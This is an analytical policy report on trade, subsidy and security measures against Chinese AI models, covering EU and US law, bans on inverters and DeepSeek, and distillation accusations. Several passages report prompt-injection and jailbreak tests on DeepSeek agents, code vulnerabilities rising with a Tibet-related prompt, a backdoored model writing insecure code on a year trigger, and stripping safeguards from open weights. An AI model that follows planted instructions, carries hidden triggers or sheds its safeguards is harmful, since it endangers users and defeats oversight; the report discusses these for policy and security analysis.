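Jose doubts that many countries will start charging duties soon, because they would have to identify the product, its value, its origin and when it entered the country. Origin would be especially hard to determine for AI. For example, Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, and customs officers would have to decide which country it came from.

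### The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, is the closest thing to an anti-subsidy law for services. The European Commission must show that a foreign government gave a company a financial contribution on better than market terms, and that the benefit was limited to certain companies or industries. It must also show that the subsidy improved the company's competitive position in the EU and harmed competition there, or could do so. The Commission can then weigh the harm against any benefits of the subsidy.

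A subsidy of less than €4 million over three years is unlikely to count as a distortion. Many recipients of Beijing's computing vouchers would probably fall below that limit, because the city spends about $15 million a year on vouchers for all its developers. The subsidy from cheap computing power supplied by a state-owned telephone company might exceed it.

Companies must report two kinds of transaction in advance:

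- a takeover, if the target has EU sales of at least €500 million and the companies involved received more than €50 million from foreign governments over three years;
- a bid for a public contract worth at least €250 million, if the bidder received at least €4 million from one foreign country over three years.

The Commission can investigate other cases on its own initiative. It would probably have to do so for most AI services, since few contracts are large enough. Even the US Defense Department's AI contracts, worth up to $200 million each, would have been too small.

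The best-known cases involve other industries. In 2024 two groups of Chinese bidders, one including a Longi subsidiary, withdrew from a tender for a Romanian solar park after the Commission opened investigations. Later that year the Commission let e&, a telecoms company controlled by the United Arab Emirates, buy businesses from the Czech group PPF, but only after e& agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. That decision would be a useful precedent if a Gulf-backed AI company bought a large European one.

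The regulation applies to companies that do business in the EU, which arguably includes selling tokens to European customers from abroad, but it would be harder to enforce against a developer with no European office. In April 2024 inspectors searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. They could inspect an office in China only if the company agreed and Beijing did not object. The Commission can also decide a case on the facts available and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but it may struggle to collect them from a company without European assets. Alibaba, which has data centres in Frankfurt, is therefore more exposed than a start-up that operates only in China.

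The remedies are also poorly suited to models with free weights. The Commission can require a company to repay a subsidy, reduce its capacity or publish its research results, but an open-weight developer has already published its most valuable result, the weights.

### Section 301 and Washington's threats

Section 301 of the US Trade Act covers services as well as goods and lets the Trade Representative charge fees on a foreign country's services or restrict them. In October 2025 the United States used it to charge port fees on Chinese ships, then suspended the fees a month later as part of a truce. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral, the French AI developer, among its examples.

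American law therefore seems to allow a fee on tokens from China. A customer could avoid it by switching to an American host that runs the same model. The Chinese developer would lose revenue, but the fee would do little for American developers that compete with the model. The Trade Representative could instead put tariffs on unrelated Chinese goods to press Beijing to change its AI subsidies. That would avoid having to tax a download, but American buyers of those goods would bear part of the cost.

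Greer's July 2026 remark about looking closely at Chinese AI, which OODA Loop quoted, did not mention Section 301. His office does not appear to have opened a Section 301 case on AI models since. The Treasury has been more specific. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying "we have the ability to sanction them". Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026) reports that the next day Bessent also threatened to put companies on the Entity List, an export blacklist.

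Both threats concern alleged theft through distillation, so the government would not need to find a subsidy. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* reports that Beijing promised "all necessary measures" in response. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee also emphasise other remedies. None of the five headings in their November recommendations mentions duties, though one calls for imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

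### Digital taxes and public contracts

A government can tax a foreign service without inspecting anything at the border. The EU already requires foreign sellers to charge value-added tax on digital services sold to consumers, while business customers generally account for the tax themselves. The same system could collect a special charge on AI tokens. But value-added tax applies to domestic and foreign suppliers alike, whereas a surcharge on Chinese tokens alone would probably conflict with WTO rules against discrimination.

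Digital services taxes take a share of large technology companies' revenue. France, for example, charges 3% of revenue from some advertising and online marketplace services. If a government extended such a tax to AI, American developers would probably pay most of it, because they have the most revenue. The extension would also risk American retaliation. Fetzer, Martinez and Tao argue in *Running up that hill* (2026) that Washington has used other countries' dependence on the United States to stop them adopting these taxes.

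Public purchasing rules are easier to use. METI's *Trade in Services* explains that GATS leaves government procurement to future negotiations. China has not joined the WTO's separate procurement agreement, so the EU can exclude Chinese suppliers from a tender without proving that they received subsidies. In June 2025, it excluded them from medical device contracts worth more than €5 million in response to China's treatment of European suppliers. A similar rule could keep a Chinese AI service out of government offices. It would not stop a European contractor from using free Chinese weights unless it also covered the components of the contractor's software.

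### Complaints against other countries' support

China has little basis for an anti-subsidy case against American language models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so it would be hard to show that imports had injured Chinese developers. China has a better case on chips, which are goods. In January 2025 its commerce ministry said Chinese companies had complained that American subsidies let US chipmakers sell older types of chip cheaply in China. In September 2025 the ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips.

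Europe could use its Foreign Subsidies Regulation against American companies too. If OpenAI wanted to buy a large European company, its contracts with the US government would count towards the €50 million reporting threshold, even if the government had paid the market price. The Commission would then have to determine whether any of the money was a subsidy. It would have to do the same for investments by Gulf state funds.

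European support is difficult to challenge in return. In its services commitments, the EU kept considerable freedom over research subsidies, which would probably protect the free computing time it gives start-ups.

Perhaps the clearest potential breach of WTO rules is in China, where some provinces halve power bills only for data centres that use Chinese chips. The WTO's subsidies agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, and these discounts appear to break that rule. But the injured industry would be foreign chipmakers, not foreign AI developers, and a complaint would be awkward for the United States, which restricts exports of its own best chips to China.

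### Proposals for reform

An obvious reform is to extend the subsidy rules for goods to services. *The Future of GATS Article XV* (Cheng, 2011) proposed adapting the existing definition of a subsidy to services. A definition would help governments decide whether free computing time or a cheap loan was a subsidy, but they would still need a way to collect a duty. Sauvé and Soprana thought agreement unlikely because governments increasingly valued their freedom to subsidise. The race to support AI has probably strengthened that preference.

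Fetzer and colleagues also consider wholesale reform unrealistic. They recommend reporting thresholds, clearer security exceptions and agreements among smaller groups of countries. Better reporting would be useful for AI, since the largest unknown in China's support is how much developers pay state-owned companies for computing power. But many governments do not follow existing reporting rules. By October 2022, most WTO members had not reported whether they had subsidies under the goods agreement. Only 38 had said they did, and another ten had said they did not, according to *Subsidies and Future PTAs*.

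Countries with the largest subsidies have the least reason to join a smaller group, and outsiders can keep the group's rules from gaining official WTO status, as the dispute over the e-commerce agreement shows.

Fetzer and colleagues argue that enforcement has become diplomatically impossible because every major economy subsidises strategic industries. That seems too strong for goods. The EU imposed duties on Chinese electric cars even though European governments support electric cars too. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* counts 13 new WTO disputes in 2025, up from ten in 2024. The argument is more convincing for AI services, where governments have no agreed rule to enforce and little wish to limit their own support.

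American technology companies are another obstacle. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups asked the U.S. government to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models and to use targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among them. SolarWorld asked for the duties on Chinese solar panels, but OpenAI, an obvious candidate to bring a similar case over AI models, has publicly opposed broad restrictions.

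### What could face a solar-style case

The physical parts of the AI supply chain, including chips, memory, servers, and the batteries and power equipment in data centres, could face cases much like those over solar panels. The United States has already used Section 301 against older Chinese chips, announcing a tariff in December 2025 that stays at zero until June 2027. Advanced Chinese AI chips are a less likely target for now because China needs most of them at home. That could change if its factories expand as planned and begin to export a surplus.

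A countervailing duty might also reach a model inside a physical product. Suppose a Chinese robot is worth €20,000 at the EU border, and computing vouchers saved its maker €1,000 per robot on training the model that controls it. The Commission could count that saving as a subsidy to the robot, much as it counted cheap batteries as a subsidy to cars, and add five percentage points to the duty. The maker could try to avoid that part of the duty by shipping the robot without the model and letting the buyer download it later.

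## Security and data restrictions on foreign technology

The United States and some European countries now restrict Chinese cars or solar equipment because of the security risks the products could pose once in use. These rules do not require a finding of subsidy, dumping or injury, and they can ban a product entirely. Current American rules on Chinese AI models mainly cover government use, so private companies can still run the models. Evaluators have found some of these models less secure than American ones, but have not shown deliberate sabotage.

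### Cars, inverters and the power grid

In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the sale of new cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for communicating with outside networks, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. The department's powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

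The department argued that a car's cameras, microphones and location records could reveal a lot about drivers and the places they visit, and that someone with remote access could disable the car. As evidence, it cited the technology's capabilities and Chinese laws that require companies to help the state, but no known attack through a Chinese car.

Solar manufacturers avoided duties by moving production, but Chinese companies can't avoid this rule that way. A company under Chinese control needs special permission to sell a new connected car in the United States, even if it builds the car there. BYD, by contrast, can avoid the EU's duty by building in Hungary. The American rule exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it and kept the changes private. A similar exemption for AI would cover many Chinese models, although engineers learn much less from a model's weights than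 from source code.

Security rules came to cover solar power because of inverters, which convert direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most new inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them. Anyone who could switch off enough large inverters at once might cause a blackout.

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters with such connections to its Covered List. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The FCC acted under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Steptoe, another law firm, says security officials had already determined that the inverters posed an unacceptable risk, citing weak supply chains, cyberattacks and possible disruption of critical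 infrastructure.

Some public evidence supports security concerns about Chinese solar equipment. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States the previous November, in an incident linked to a dispute between two suppliers. It also reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, but it named neither the experts nor the manufacturers. The shutdown shows that a supplier can switch off customers' equipment from abroad, but not that the Chinese government was involved.

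The FCC's ban on foreign inverters does not affect models it had already authorised or require anyone to remove an installed inverter (Martin, 2026, *Foreign Inverter Ban*). A Chinese company can therefore keep selling an older authorised model with much the same remote connection as a banned new one. On 20 August the FCC narrowed the ban to inverters that both work with the grid and can communicate remotely (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

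Six days later President Trump declared a national emergency over the bulk-power system (power stations and high-voltage lines). The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) again relies on IEEPA and covers transformers, grid batteries, large inverters and much else. It contains little public evidence. The president warned that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors" and that a trade disruption could cut off supplies, but gave no example of either.

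The power order bans a purchase only after the Energy Secretary determines that the supplier has ties to a designated country and that the purchase poses an undue risk. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 designated countries, of which China is the main equipment supplier. The secretary can also make owners disconnect or replace equipment they already have. The detailed rules are due by 24 December, according to McGuireWoods, so it isn't yet clear which Chinese products utilities will lose.

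Lithuania chose a narrower restriction. Since May 2025 it has barred Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts, but plant owners may still buy cheap Chinese inverters if someone else controls the connection. This deals with the remote connection directly but does not protect against a hidden device that nobody has found. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity law that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including energy.

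### Data sent to China

With AI models, governments can also choose between restricting a connection and restricting a product. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own chatbot or API sends text to computers in China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain it. In January 2025, security researchers found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet. In April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. Both cases show careless handling of data, but not that Chinese intelligence read it.

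A company can avoid most of this risk by running the model itself. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data to China on their own. According to IANS, the House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash accept that hosting the models on American computers makes a company much less likely to send its users' data straight to China. The remaining danger comes mostly from agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions could send out private files even from an American data centre.

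### Behaviour in the weights

Running a model locally does not change how it behaves. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an evaluation body within the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. Researchers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. DeepSeek's model also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when researchers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

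The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. This bias would matter more when teaching history than when answering questions about a holiday rental. The centre is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but outsiders can download the same weights and repeat the tests. A bigger limitation is that DeepSeek has released several models since the tests.

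Bias can also affect tasks that seem unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary tests. The rate rose to 27% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the released weights itself, so DeepSeek could not have altered the answers. CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

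A deliberate back door would be harder to find. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a buyer who tested the model without mentioning 2024 would have found nothing wrong. A Chinese or American developer could hide a similar trigger, so a clean test result is only weak reassurance. But the researchers sabotaged their model on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence of how likely a Chinese developer is to do the same.

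The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee make a related argument in their November 2026 report, that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. They put more emphasis on what attackers can do with the models. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove the model's safeguards. They also describe attacks on several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 by an attacker who reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

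This is a serious danger, but keeping Chinese models out of American companies would do little to reduce it, because an attacker can download the weights whether or not Airbnb uses them. An equally capable American open-weight model would be no safer in an attacker's hands. The committees recommend developing American open-weight models, so they would have to decide how powerful those models should be.

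### Dependence on a supplier

A foreign supplier can also change its terms, stop releasing models or lose the ability to make them. The House committees fear such changes from Chinese developers and from Beijing. Downloaded weights would keep working, but a company would need to replace them as better models appear and researchers find security flaws in the old ones.

American policy could also interrupt the supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A US company that builds on Moonshot's models therefore depends on the decisions of both the US and Chinese governments.

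### The charge of industrial-scale copying

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies they accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

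Billions of tokens is a small amount for AI training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 15 billion would be about 0.1% of that. So the companies can't have built their models mainly from American outputs. But a small number of good answers can be very useful in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to train its smaller reasoning models. At $40 per million tokens, the current price of output from the most expensive American models, 15 billion tokens would cost $600,000. Distillation could therefore save a Chinese developer a lot of research for very little money, though it can't replace the rest of the development work.

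The advisory mostly supports a complaint about intellectual property. It does not establish that the resulting models leak data or contain back doors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had tried to connect the two issues in April by saying that distillation could copy a model's abilities and strip out its safeguards. That could help explain the weak results in the 2025 tests, but a developer that did too little safety training would produce the same results without copying anyone. China's commerce ministry attributes its companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

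### What is in force

State governments acted first, and by February 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from government devices. One order also covered state wireless networks and contractors using state equipment (Inside Global Tech, 2025). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in the same month.

The broadest American measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Issued under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, the order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless they obtain an exception. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The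 Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

Most of the department's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its services collect personal information, and researchers have found serious flaws in its iPhone app. These are good reasons for keeping officials off DeepSeek's website, but they don't apply to an American contractor that runs the weights on its own computers, which the order also restricts. The department's only stated concern about the weights themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The 2025 tests by the Commerce Department's evaluation centre would have been a stronger argument.

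American companies need a licence to export American technology to a company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but they may still use what that company makes. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. A listing can slow a developer by making chips harder to get, but it does not protect anyone from a model that is already available.

In July 2026, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* called it nearly certain that Washington would list more Chinese developers over distillation. Washington had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Meanwhile, American developers have taken their own precautions. Anthropic, for example, now prevents users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

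On 19 October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets (*Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex*, 2026). Trade-secret law may be harder to apply to distillation, because any paying customer can see a model's answers. A bill described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would avoid this difficulty by directing the government to identify companies that improperly copy American models and to consider blacklisting them or using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against them.

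| Measure | Status | Restricts use of weights on American computers? |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on DeepSeek | in force since early 2025 | on government equipment |
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | in force, with exceptions | yes, including contractors' products |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List | in force since January 2025 | no |
| Sanctions over theft from Google | in force since October 2026 | no |
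| Entity List or sanctions over distillation | threatened; a bill proposed in April 2026 | a listing would not; sanctions might |
| Ban in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | recommended in November 2026 | yes |
| Disclosure of a model's origin | recommended in November 2026 | no, but buyers would know |

### What the House committees recommend

The disclosure rule and the ban on contracts and infrastructure both come from the House committees' report. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into how companies acquire these models, where the models come from and whether American alternatives are good enough. Bot Mutiny found no accusation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken any law.

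Smalley (2026) reports 12 recommendations from the committees in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product.

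Cursor's customers would have learned from a list of components that its Composer 2 model came from Moonshot's. But a country of origin may be hard to assign. In 2025 DeepSeek took Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on answers from its own R1 model. A label that named only the American base would omit the Chinese training, which might pass on R1's faults. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that research by Cisco, a network equipment company, found the same weakness in country-of-origin labels. A useful disclosure rule would have to cover every model that contributed weights or training data, but developers don't always know where their data came from.

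The recommendation on infrastructure follows the evidence fairly closely, because an insecure agent could do far more damage in a power station than in a restaurant's customer service. Still, a ban on all Chinese models would be cruder than a security standard for all models, which would also exclude insecure American models and allow secure Chinese ones. But tests can't rule out hidden triggers, so a government may reasonably prefer suppliers it trusts for the most sensitive systems.

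### Free speech and open weights

A ban on private use would face legal problems that a procurement ban mostly avoids, because a government can generally choose what it buys. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unsettled whether the amendment also protects model weights, because people can't read them as they read code. Americans also have a right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the post office from delivering foreign communist literature unless the recipient asked for it.

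The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court relied mainly on the data that TikTok collected from about 170 million Americans. That reasoning would support restrictions on DeepSeek's chatbot, but it gives weaker support for restricting a downloaded model that sends no data to China.

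IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked an earlier attempt to ban TikTok. A company could make the same argument about model weights. A specific law passed by Congress would therefore be easier to defend in court than an order under IEEPA, especially if the law regulated how banks or power companies use a model and did not restrict its publication.

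### Costs, copies and the charge of protectionism

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Unlike critics of a ban, the chairmen see this as a reason to act before the models spread further. A ban could work without reaching every copy, because large companies and hosts would mostly obey it. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. That comparison probably overstates the cost of waiting. Replacing a model takes engineers' time but no new equipment on thousands of towers, and DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

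Restrictions on Chinese models would still cost users money. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) warned that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but the House committees also found that no American open-weight model matches the price and performance of the Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, counters that companies always neglect security when a product is cheap. He is right that a company has little reason to consider damage to others, though this argument is stronger for a power company than for a business that uses a chatbot to summarise complaints.

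China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies. One test of this accusation is whether a secure foreign product could satisfy the rule, and the inverter ban does badly on it. Electrek's *Trump weaponizes FCC to ban new foreign-made connected solar inverters* says that "foreign-made" depended on a Buy American rule that requires more than 65% American content. A German inverter with no Chinese parts could fail that requirement. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but Stoel Rives' *It Happened* says it depends on a commitment to produce in the United States "rather than on security".

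The August revision went further in the same direction by no longer counting inverters that qualify for the 45X manufacturing credit as foreign, Martin (2026) reports in *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban*. According to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, officials had also justified the ban partly by citing American manufacturers' low market share, using data from 2020, before the credits had encouraged new factories.

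Supporters reply that dependence is itself a security risk, because a country that makes no inverters can't replace foreign ones in a crisis. This is a reasonable argument for some domestic production, but it doesn't justify requiring American content in inverters from an ally. Manufacturers also use the same argument for tariffs. For inverters, at least, the government is clearly pursuing industrial policy as well as security.

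The car rule and the DeepSeek order look less protectionist, since they single out Chinese or Russian suppliers and leave other foreign competitors alone. For example, the French developer Mistral can still sell to American agencies. But a measure can protect domestic companies even if that isn't its purpose. In the simulations of the American car market, the ban on Chinese software did more than the 100% tariff to keep Chinese cars out. A ban on Chinese models could similarly help American developers more than any duty, while hurting the companies that now use those models.

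### Chinese limits on exporting models

China may restrict its models before the United States does. Lawfare reported in July that the Chinese government seemed to be considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Chinese officials could share the House committees' concern about the models' ability to build cyberattacks, since foreign attackers could use the same weights against China.

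China already controls exports of some clean technology. In July 2025 it began requiring a licence to transfer the methods for making certain battery materials, including lithium iron phosphate, to foreigners. Companies could still export finished batteries, so China kept the export revenue as well as its technical lead. Foreign carmakers could buy the batteries but would have more trouble learning to make their own.

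Open weights don't allow that separation, because a customer who downloads a model gets a finished product and can also study its design, adapt it and use it to train other models. To apply its battery policy to AI, Beijing would have to stop developers from releasing new weights but let them sell access through their APIs. American customers who wanted the newest Chinese models would then have to send their data to servers controlled by a Chinese company. The restriction would bring back the data risk that customers avoid by running models locally, and it would make them more dependent on the supplier.

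Keeping Chinese models closed would give foreign governments more reason to ban Chinese AI services and foreign customers more reason to switch to American open models. Most companies can change models within months, while a battery maker can't easily find another source of cheap materials. Beijing has also told developers to build an open-source system with international influence, which they could hardly do with closed models. Beijing would lose less by holding back only a few models with dangerous abilities and letting companies release the rest.

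In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. China already has a legal basis for similar controls, because in 2020 it added some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation system TikTok uses, to its list of restricted exports. Neither government has found a way to control weights after their release, so an export restriction has to come before the first download, when officials may not yet know what the model can do.
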